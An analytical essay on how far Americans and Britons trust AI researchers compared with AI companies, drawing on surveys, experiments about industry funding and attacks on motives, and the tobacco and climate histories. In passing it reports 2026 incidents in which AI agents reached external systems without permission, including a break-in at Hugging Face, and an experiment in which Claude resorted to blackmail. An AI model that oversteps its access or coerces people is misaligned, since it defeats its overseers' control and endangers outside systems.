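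Respondents gave 13 ratings from 1 to 5, which Walter and colleagues grouped into five factors. A higher score in the table always means a more favorable view of the scientists, so the low scores for unintended consequences mean that many people thought AI science caused such consequences.

| Factor | What people rated | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
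| Credibility | Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| | Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| | Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Don't feel superior to others | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| | Don't cause unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| | Don't cut corners to get grants and publish | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Lack of bias | Give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
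| | Overcome human and political biases | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Catch mistakes through peer review | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| | Act to prevent further fraud | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Benefit | Have benefited the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| | Have benefited people like me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

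Scientists in general scored 3.60 for trustworthiness in 2024 and 3.56 in 2025, so AI scientists were about 0.6 points behind in both years. AI scientists also scored much lower on shared values, benefits and unintended consequences. But people thought they were only slightly more likely than other scientists to cut corners, and almost as likely to act against fraud. The public seems to worry more about what AI research leads to, and whether the researchers share its values, than about sloppy work.

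The overall rating of AI scientists didn't change significantly between the two years. Of the 13 scores, 12 rose slightly and only trustworthiness fell, by 0.02 points. Allowing roughly for sampling error, the true change in trustworthiness was probably between a fall of 0.15 and a rise of 0.11. Even a fall of 0.15 would be only a quarter of the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general.

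Walter and colleagues conclude that the negative ratings reflect more than a passing panic about a new technology, because the ratings didn't improve as more people started using AI. They may be right, but one year is a short time to test this.

The ratings also depended much less on politics than ratings of other scientists did. The average liberal rated climate science 1.32 points higher than the average conservative did, but for AI the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025.

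The ratings also predicted people's views on policy less well for AI. Together with political ideology, they explained 61% of the variation in support for federal funding of climate research, but only 20% for AI research in 2025. Funding is different from safety rules, but this result is a reason to doubt that a small change in trust would greatly change what people want from the government.

### How much of this is distrust

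An average near 3 could mean that most people have no opinion, or that the public is split between admirers and critics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives the full answers from the first survey about AI scientists. In February 2024, 28% of respondents agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, 27% disagreed and 45% neither agreed nor disagreed.

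The half of the panel who gave these answers had rated scientists in general three months earlier, when 63% called them trustworthy, 12% disagreed and 24% took no position. For AI scientists, the share who disagreed was 15 points higher and the share who took no position was 21 points higher. More than half of the shortfall in trust therefore came from people who were undecided or wouldn't say.

About half of people (49%) called AI scientists competent, and only 11% disagreed. But 35% disagreed that AI scientists shared their values, while 15% agreed. Since trust requires confidence in both skill and intentions, researchers who want people to believe their warnings may gain little by demonstrating their skill.

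In the same survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked all 1,555 respondents how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". There was no neutral option:

| Group | Not at all or a little | A moderate amount | A lot or a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| Scientists | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Climate scientists | 34% | 26% | 39% |
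| Journalists | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Religious leaders | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| AI scientists | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Business leaders | 63% | 32% | 4–5% |

On this question, a majority had little or no trust in AI scientists, although only 27% of those who rated AI scientists' trustworthiness had disagreed that they were trustworthy. Some respondents may believe that AI scientists are honest but doubt that these scientists work for people like themselves. Others may have had no opinion until they had to answer the question. A campaigner could therefore quote the same survey to argue that most Americans distrust AI scientists or that only about a quarter do.

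The low figure for AI scientists is probably about AI, not a tendency to trust any named speciality less than "scientists". In February 2026, 69% of Americans trusted vaccine scientists at least a moderate amount to act in their interest, and 70% trusted scientists in general, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026). The two figures were close even though vaccine scientists had faced repeated attacks by then, including false claims that vaccines cause autism.

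### Whether trust fell before 2024

AI scientists might have lost trust before the panel first rated them in February 2024, since ChatGPT had come out more than a year earlier. During that time, the share of Americans who called scientists in general trustworthy fell from 67% in February 2023 to 55% in February 2024. It was 55% again in February 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

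Over those three years, the share who disagreed that scientists were trustworthy rose only from 10% to 11%, while the share who took no position rose from 23% to 34%. If opinion of AI scientists changed in the same way in 2023, trust in them fell, but the people on the panel had no chance to report it.

The size of the general decline depends heavily on the question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025, 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). That share fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It dipped to 73% in 2023 and then returned to 77%.

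Answers to Annenberg's question about people's interests were similarly stable, with 72% trusting scientists at least a moderate amount in 2024 and 70% in both 2025 and 2026. But the share who didn't trust scientists at all rose from 6% to 11% over the same period. The group of people who are unlikely to listen to any scientist can grow even when the size of the trusting majority is stable.

These trends are a poor substitute for ratings of AI scientists, whom the public sees very differently. An older survey on AI by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, may be a better baseline. It found that 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the military, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019).

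The four-point gap between that 50% and the 46% who trusted AI scientists at least a moderate amount in 2024 is weak evidence of a decline. Zhang and Dafoe asked about trust in university researchers to build AI, while the 2024 survey asked about trust in AI scientists to serve people's interests. Either difference could easily move the result by four points.

### Trust in researchers compared with developers

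The lobbying argument depends on how much the public trusts AI scientists compared with business leaders. In 2024, the share of Americans with at least moderate trust in AI scientists was only 9 percentage points higher than the share for business leaders, while the share for scientists in general was 35 points higher.

By February 2025, trust in business leaders had fallen from 37% to 30%, while AI scientists' rating for trustworthiness had hardly changed. This suggests that, if anything, trust in AI scientists rose relative to trust in business leaders, which is the opposite of what the lobbying argument assumes. The evidence is weak, though, because the two results come from different questions, and "business leaders" includes people who run supermarkets and banks as well as AI companies.

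A survey for the Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), asked more directly whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. It interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The most trusted groups included university AI researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. Respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders significantly less, and one in five trusted nobody.

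The sponsoring institute wants strict rules for advanced AI and accuses many developers of obstructing them, so it benefits from evidence that the public prefers outside experts. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69% would look to "AI researchers" or international bodies. That figure is too high to use as a measure of trust in researchers, because some of the 69% may have chosen only an international body.

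The respondents also read descriptions of very powerful AI and considered lists of its possible benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they did this before choosing whom to trust, it may have made them warier of the companies.

Even so, some of the survey's findings don't help its sponsor. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. People who fear AI don't necessarily trust the researchers who warn about it. The 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, so a developer that wanted to improve its standing relative to professors might start with that group.

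In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot of trust. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 Pew study in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The difference between these results may not reflect a steep fall in trust, because people can think worse of a chief executive than of his company. The polls also don't show whether people trust researchers more than AI companies or their leaders, which would require asking the same people the same question about each group.

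British evidence shows how much a scientist's employer matters. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers* gives these results for 2025, when it asked people whether they trusted scientists to follow the rules and regulations of their profession:

| Employer | Trust a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|
| Universities | 87% |
| Charities | 84% |
| Environmental groups | 77% |
| Government | 69% |
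| Pharmaceutical companies | 60% |
| Other private companies | 48% |

Since 2019, trust in scientists at private companies had fallen by 9 points, while trust in university scientists had hardly changed. University scientists' lead had therefore grown, even though overall trust had fallen. If trust in AI researchers followed the same pattern, it would have fallen overall, and developers would be in a weaker position than before.

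Trust in government scientists also fell, from 76% to 69%. This could matter for the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff are independent of developers but work for the government. But none of these figures is about AI in particular, and following the rules is only part of being trustworthy, since a scientist at a developer could obey every rule and still keep quiet about a worrying test result.

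Many Americans seem to accept company funding for AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 52% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 47% who supported federal funding. Support for industry funding was 65% among people with a high regard for science as an institution and 42% among those with a low regard for it.

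People who think well of science also tend to accept company-funded research, which suggests that the public doesn't have to choose between trusting scientists and trusting companies. A scandal at a university might make some people more suspicious of developers' research as well, in which case developers would gain no advantage over university researchers.

### Whom people picture when they hear "AI scientist"

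The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about "scientists working on artificial intelligence", which includes both professors and company engineers. The average rating can therefore stay the same even if trust in one group changes a great deal relative to the other.

Suppose half the public pictures a professor and rates her 3.5 for trustworthiness, while the other half pictures a company engineer and rates him 2.5. The average is 3.0, close to the real score. The table shows three changes that could follow.

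| Situation | Share picturing an engineer | Professors' rating | Engineers' rating | Average | Professors' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Professors gain trust, engineers lose it | 50% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Professors lose trust, engineers gain it | 50% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| More people think of companies | 60% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

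The lobbying argument predicts the third row, but a poll about "AI scientists" would show no change in that case. In the last row, the poll would show a fall even though nobody has changed their mind about anyone. More people may now think of companies when they hear "AI scientists", because researchers and executives from Anthropic and OpenAI featured heavily in the news in September 2026.

The numbers are invented, but people do make distinctions of this kind when asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans had confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies in February 2026, significantly more than had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Americans might make a similar distinction between Anthropic's researchers and its chief executive, but they would need to have heard of the group they were asked about. Few voters are likely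 to know what METR does, so many answers to a question about "independent evaluators" could be guesses.

### What happened after the summer of 2026

The latest ratings by Walter and colleagues are from February 2025, twenty months before October 2026. The Hugging Face break-in, the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown have all happened since then. These events could have raised or lowered trust. Someone who read about the break-in might conclude that AI researchers are reckless, or that the ones who had warned about rogue agents were right.

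The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from that year, but neither included a question about trust in AI scientists. The second survey ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the reaction to the break-in.

The surveys show why general opinion of AI is a poor proxy for trust in researchers. The centre interviewed people in February–March and again in June–July, with 1,241 people taking part in both rounds. Between the two full samples, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. If attitudes to data centres can shift this much while the overall view of AI barely changes, trust in researchers could also have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

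The polls of September and October 2026 don't settle whether trust in AI researchers has fallen. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that people told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm, and that 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A person can hold both opinions because she believes AI researchers' warnings or because she distrusts everyone who works on AI.

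None of the surveys described here tracks trust in university and company AI researchers separately over time. They therefore can't show whether the events of 2026 damaged trust in researchers, or whether trust in university researchers rose or fell relative to trust in developers.

A better survey could ask each respondent about one group, chosen at random from university AI researchers, company AI researchers, non-profit evaluators and company leaders. Everyone would answer the same specific question, such as whether they would believe this group if it said a new model was safe to release, with "don't know" as an option. A second question, directly relevant to the complaint about conflicts of interest, could ask whether the group is open about who pays for its work. In February 2026, 55% of Americans trusted vaccine scientists to be honest about this, according to the Annenberg Public Policy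 Center.

Detecting a fall in trust would require a large survey. When about 780 people rate a group, as in February 2024, the margin of error is roughly 5 points. A change of less than about 7 points between two separate surveys of that size could easily be chance, so a fall in trust from 50% to 45% might go undetected. Interviewing the same people again would help, because it would show who had changed their minds.

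New survey questions, however well designed, would have no results from before the summer of 2026 to compare with. Pollsters could partly get around this by also repeating the old question about "scientists working on artificial intelligence", which has faults but was asked in February 2024 and February 2025.

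## What makes people lose trust in experts

Experiments about trust in other scientists can suggest what would damage trust in AI researchers, though polls can't show whether the events of 2026 did. In a typical experiment, people read slightly different descriptions of a scientist, for example with or without a company sponsor, and then rate the scientist or the work. Ratings drop most when readers have a reason to doubt the scientist's motives, and change little when the description calls the scientist sloppy.

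Most of these experiments are about food, medicine or the climate, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. They also use different scales. Dividing each drop in trust by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, makes the results easier to compare. Researchers usually call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

### Money from industry

People who can't evaluate a study themselves may judge it by who took part. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested this on 526 Americans, who read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. Each person saw one of the 15 combinations and rated how fairly those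 partners would do the research, for instance whether they would hide awkward findings.

Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. In a second experiment, which had 627 participants and used a study of genetically modified grain, the drop was 0.73 points. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to act on the results. Including the non-profit raised the rating, but by less than half as much as including Kellogg's lowered it.

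| Who does the research | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Purdue and Kellogg's | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |

In the trans fats experiment, Purdue scored 1.53 points more than Kellogg's when each worked alone. Together, they scored only 0.59 points more than Kellogg's alone. Each number in the table comes from between 26 and 42 people, so the exact differences are uncertain. But if the same thing happens in AI, a university lab that takes OpenAI's money could lose much of its advantage over OpenAI, while OpenAI loses nothing.

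The penalty might be larger in AI. Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's because students in a pre-test liked it better than similar companies. In contrast, Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that negative views of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each outweighed positive ones by 20 to 42 points in a May 2026 poll of 1,566 registered voters. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises companies on public opinion, so it has some interest in finding that they have a problem.

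Studies outside the United States have found a similar penalty. The review *The commercialization of university-based research* cites a 2012 study of more than 1,000 people in Alberta, Canada, whose trust in university research on human tissue fell quickly if the research had ties to industry. It also cites Australian research in which private funding reduced public support for stem cell research.

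Specialists may react differently. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which 206 Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a clinical trial that disclosed industry funding, and 187 read one that didn't. The first group rated the clinical trial's credibility at 4.64 and the second at 4.76, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the result was positive or negative mattered more to the psychiatrists, who rated studies with negative findings 0.81 points higher than those with positive ones. An official with technical advisers might therefore pay less attention to a researcher's funding than voters do.

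It isn't clear how much industry funding reduces trust in AI research. About half of the Americans Eom and colleagues surveyed supported such funding, but someone can want companies to pay for research and still doubt the results.

### Attacks on experts' motives

An opponent can take advantage of this suspicion without finding anything wrong with the research. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and 199 other American adults scientific claims that were invented or unfamiliar. In one, a Dr Martinez said a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence criticising the study or the scientist. The table shows how much each criticism lowered people's opinion of the claim on a six-point scale.

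| Criticism | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

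The differences between the first four rows could be due to chance, and the drops in the last two are too small to distinguish from zero. So naming a scientist's sponsor did about as much damage as pointing out a serious flaw in his study. The effect of a conflict of interest was 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among other adults. Hardwig had expected charges of a conflict of interest to work better on lay people than on a scientist's peers.

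Barnes and colleagues measured belief in the claim, not trust in the scientist, and nobody answered the criticism on his behalf. The participants also had no earlier opinion about the foot powder, whereas many people already have one about AI.

*‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, notes that people generally rate scientists' motives (their integrity and concern for others) below their competence. The 2024 ratings of AI scientists show the same pattern.

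A campaign against scientists can succeed without persuading everyone. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) argues that adversaries can find and exploit "pockets" of distrust even while overall trust in science stays high. Vaccines may be an example. IPS Journal's *Tech’s own goal* reports that the share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, and attributes the decline more to falling trust in institutions than to new evidence. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest, which shows how common the tactic is but not how much of the decline it caused. Sobkowicz's argument is theoretical, and he thinks the data are too fragmentary to show whether support for science is close to collapse.

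In AI, the effect of an attack depends on its target. The accusation that Anthropic uses warnings to win favourable rules could damage Anthropic, a developer. Sacks's claim that METR, an evaluator, is too close to Anthropic puts METR's reputation at risk, which could benefit Anthropic's rivals if METR later criticises their models.

### Taking a position on policy

Many scientists worry that people will stop seeing them as neutral if they call for a policy. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post by him. The post had six versions, ranging from a description of recent evidence to a call for particular policies.

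Wilson kept his credibility when he called for action on climate change, and even when he wanted to cut emissions from coal plants, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that drop as slight. People's opinion of scientists as a group didn't noticeably change.

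Which policy an expert supports may therefore matter more than whether they take a side at all. If so, an AI researcher who calls for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, probably risks less trust than one who calls for a pause in development, which 48% support.

The experiment was limited because Wilson wrote only one post, which is easy to ignore, and said nothing openly partisan. When the study came out, the climate scientist Simon Donner wrote that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like, according to a publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

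Experts can hurt their reputation just by describing a danger if the subject is controversial. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) had 808 American adults read part of a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson, who warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather without proposing any policies. Readers thought he was more conservative when he warned about marijuana and more liberal when he warned about climate change.

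Wilson's credibility was 0.56 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) lower on marijuana than on flu. On climate change, it was 0.33 points lower than on flu but not significantly lower than on severe weather. His apparent conservatism on marijuana lowered his credibility among liberals and raised it among conservatives.

Scientists who warn about AI probably lose less trust for political reasons than those who warn about climate change, because liberals and conservatives differ much less in how they rate AI scientists than in how they rate climate scientists. The loss could grow if one party made AI safety its own cause.

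### Party politics

Party politics has changed who distrusts scientists more than it has changed the overall level of trust. Americans' trust in scientists has been high and stable for half a century compared with other institutions, according to *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026). Fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did, and now they trust them substantially less than Democrats do.

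Schulman and colleagues attribute this reversal to changes in who supports each party. Religious people and people without a college degree, for example, have trusted scientists less than others throughout the period, but their party loyalties have shifted.

Suppose 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates trust scientists. If graduates make up 60% of one party and 40% of the other, then 62% of the first party and 58% of the second trust scientists. If the two parties swap their shares of graduates, the gap reverses without anyone changing their mind about science.

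A partisan gap is therefore poor evidence that people have lost trust, but it can still affect policy, because a Republican senator now answers to more distrustful voters than she would have fifty years ago. Schulman and colleagues also found that Democrats think the gap is more than twice its real size. A Democratic legislator who makes this mistake might not seek Republican support for a bill that researchers recommend.

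A scientist's political party matters too. In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) asked 1,005 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary scientists as advisers to local government. The scientists differed in party, employer, field, race and sex. Party and professional background were prominent influences on people's choices.

AI safety has supporters on both the left and the right for now. The Straits Times reports that Bernie Sanders, a progressive senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, have both called for federal action. Researchers who become closely associated with either man might lose the trust of the other's supporters.

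### Experts who disagree

When two experts contradict each other in public, at least one must be wrong, and most people can't tell which. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which people with less education were more likely to blame disagreement on incompetence, while those with more education were more likely to blame bias, chance or the difficulty of the subject.

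In their own experiment, van Antwerpen and colleagues had 105 Australian students read 16 short news stories. In one, a scientist said that a bird called the northern black swift flies higher on moonlit nights. Each story then quoted a critic who called the finding debatable. Sometimes the critic was a specialist in the subject, and sometimes they had a personal or financial stake in it.

The students trusted the original scientist 0.39 standard deviations less when the critic was a specialist. Two further samples, of 110 and 105 people, gave the same general result, but mostly ignored whether the critic had a stake in the matter.

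This seems to conflict with the strong reactions to Kellogg's and to Dr Martinez's sponsor. The results probably differ because van Antwerpen and colleagues mentioned the stake only in passing, in the critic's job description, and because the stake belonged to the critic rather than the main scientist. A conflict of interest may do little damage to trust unless someone draws attention to it.

The experiment can't show how far disagreement itself lowers trust, because every story included some. It does suggest that a company with a weak case would benefit from recruiting real specialists. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* describes how the Portman Group, an alcohol industry body, offered five academics large fees to write anonymous criticism of a World Health Organization review of alcohol policy. A whistleblower revealed the plan.

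AI developers employ their own experts. If an outside evaluator reports that a developer's model can plan a cyberattack and one of the developer's scientists calls the finding debatable, readers may notice his expertise but overlook the fact that the developer pays him.

### Warnings that seem to fail

People may stop listening to researchers whose warnings don't come true, though none of the experiments above tested this. How much a failed warning should affect trust depends on how confidently the researcher made it.

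Suppose a listener hears Evan Hubinger's warning of extinction and thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If the decade passes safely, she should lower the chance that Hubinger was right from 50% to 47% (0.9 / 1.9). If he had put the risk at 90%, she should instead lower it to 9% (0.1 / 1.1).

Listeners may not distinguish between giving a probability of extinction and predicting it, especially if they remember the word "extinction" but not the percentage. A correct forecast of extinction also couldn't earn the forecaster any trust, because nobody would be left to give credit. Warnings about smaller harms can look wrong because they helped prevent those harms. If an evaluator reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, the public sees only that no harm occurred.

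The dispute over AI timelines, or how soon AI will reach certain abilities, creates a similar problem. A researcher who says that AI will do most office work by a particular year will be plainly wrong if it doesn't. Cautious forecasts don't necessarily protect trust either, because a researcher who says this is decades away could look complacent if it happens next year. Company executives also make such forecasts, and a missed date might hurt them as much as it hurts a professor.

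One person's mistake may not damage trust in the whole field. Kotcher and colleagues found no noticeable effect on trust in scientists as a group when Wilson lost credibility over nuclear power. But the damage could spread further in AI, where a few prominent people dominate the debate.

### Whether talk of catastrophe has damaged trust

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that "hype about AI's danger has done real damage to trust in our field." He blames leading AI companies for much of it, because he thinks they compare AI to nuclear weapons to make their products seem powerful. He also accuses news reports of exaggerating the blackmail experiment with Anthropic's Claude.

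Ng cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. In China, 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. The survey shows that Americans are wary of AI, but it doesn't show that talk of catastrophe caused their wariness. It also didn't measure opinion of the people who study AI.

The timing partly fits Ng's account. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to the Pew figures in IPS Journal. But ChatGPT came out in between, and people who used it could have formed their own opinions. Ng mentions other reasons for distrust, such as fear of layoffs, deepfakes and harmful advice from chatbots.

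Other evidence suggests that these everyday fears matter more. When the May 2026 poll asked voters how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job losses and 32% mentioned misinformation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has often warned about AI, was also less unpopular than some other technology executives. Negative views of him outweighed positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 for Sam Altman and 66 for Mark Zuckerberg. This comparison is only weak evidence against Ng, since Amodei is probably less well known and people may dislike Zuckerberg because of Facebook.

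Researchers who warn about catastrophe can argue that silence would damage trust more. If an accident happened and people learned that researchers had seen it coming, they might suspect the researchers of keeping quiet to protect their careers. Many vaccine sceptics already believe that companies and regulators hide harmful side effects. The worst damage in Barnes and colleagues' table came from dishonesty in earlier work, though they didn't test concealment.

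Whether this answer works depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose that hiding a real danger would reduce trust in researchers three times as much as a false alarm, and that the public always finds out. Then warning preserves more trust if the chance of danger is above 25%. If the chance is 10%, warning preserves more trust only if hiding a real danger would reduce trust more than nine times as much as a false alarm. Researchers also have a better reason to warn, which is to prevent the harm.

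Ng wants people in AI to "speak truthfully about both benefits and harms", and most researchers who warn about AI would say they already do. They disagree with him about how large the dangers are. A researcher who honestly estimates a 10% chance of extinction will sound to Ng like she is spreading hype, but she would not deserve the public's trust if she gave a lower number to keep it.

### Accidents

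An accident can change people's minds without an expert persuading them. In several incidents in 2026, developers' AI agents reached external systems without permission during tests and training.

In polls, the effect on opinion appeared small. In September, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the two polls were about the same size, a change of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. The August poll may also have been too late to serve as a baseline, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in July. By September, people had also heard about the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown.

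Developers may not have had much trust to lose. In the May poll, voters were asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%.

The polls asked about AI and companies, not researchers. Independent researchers would probably suffer more from an accident caused by an outside evaluator.

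### Which causes would help developers

The table ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that they lower trust in experts or belief in their claims, not by how much harm they could do. The last column is a judgement about AI, since the experiments didn't compare AI researchers with developers.

| Rank | Cause | Evidence | Could researchers lose trust while developers don't? |
|---|---|---|---|
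| 1 | Industry funding | Several experiments with medium to large effects on lay people | Yes, if independent researchers take developers' money |
| 2 | Attacks on motives | Two experiments with medium effects on belief | Yes, if the attacks are only on researchers |
| 3 | Expert disagreement | Three experiments, but none without disagreement | Yes, if company scientists dispute outsiders' findings |
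| 4 | Advocacy | Two experiments with mostly small effects that depend on the subject | Yes, but probably not by much |
| 5 | Party politics | Good evidence of a partisan gap, but not of an overall fall | Possibly, among one party's voters |
| 6 | Accidents | Polls that can't separate their effect from other news | Unlikely, unless an evaluator is to blame |
| 7 | Failed warnings | Mainly argument | Yes, if the warnings came from outside the companies |

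The first two causes are the most useful to a developer that wants to weaken its critics, and they can work together. A company could fund a university lab for good reasons, and a lobbyist could later cite the grant as a reason to ignore the lab's warnings about a rival company.

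## What happened in tobacco, climate and nuclear policy

Making people doubt an expert helps a lobbyist only if it changes a decision, and the experiments on trust don't measure whether it does. The histories of cigarettes, climate change and nuclear testing also cover decisions, because in each case a law or treaty eventually passed or failed. British beef is a useful contrast, since the official advice lost the public's trust by turning out to be wrong.

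The four cases can show whether distrust came before the lobbyists' success, as the lobbying argument requires. They are not enough to prove a general rule, especially since people remember them partly for their drama.

### Tobacco companies borrowed scientists' credibility

The research council that American cigarette makers set up in the 1950s was part of a much longer campaign. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the industry recruited respected scientists to help create doubt. One was Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1979 he took charge of a programme through which the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds planned to give $45 million to medical research.

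This strategy worked only if people trusted scientists. A former head of the Academy who called the link between smoking and cancer unproven might have convinced many people who would not have believed a cigarette company.

Tobacco companies also used charities that people trusted. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes internal documents from British American Tobacco, which supported a liver foundation in Beijing. The company wanted the foundation to persuade China's health ministry to worry more about diseases such as hepatitis and less about smoking. The company recognised that it couldn't credibly make this argument itself. In the United States, the Young Women's Christian Association lost its funding from Philip Morris after signing a public letter criticising tobacco marketing.

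The documents are unusually good evidence of what the companies intended. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted in Hiscott).

It is harder to say how much delay the campaign caused, because legislators passed a weak law even after the government's own experts had given clear advice. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. A year later, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a stronger one.

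A rival explanation is that the industry would have won these early fights without creating any doubt, because politicians who accepted the Surgeon General's findings still had reasons to oppose him. Tobacco was important to the economies of several southern states, whose members of Congress held powerful committee posts. Governments collected taxes on cigarettes, and more than 40% of American adults smoked.

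Stricter rules came slowly. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American television and radio in 1971. In the 1990s, whistleblowers and lawsuits revealed how much tobacco companies had privately known about the dangers of smoking. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco.

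By then 45 years had passed since the Surgeon General's report. The medical evidence had grown and fewer people smoked, so the documents were only part of the cause. But they badly damaged trust in the companies, and the companies lost influence. The World Health Organization's guidelines on tobacco control now recommend that governments regulate the industry's charitable activities where they can.

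### The climate scientists' emails came after the bill was in trouble

In November 2009, someone released more than 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating data, and the affair became known as "Climategate". Several investigations found no support for the claim. Soon after the emails were released, reporters discovered that an international scientific assessment had predicted far too early a date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers.

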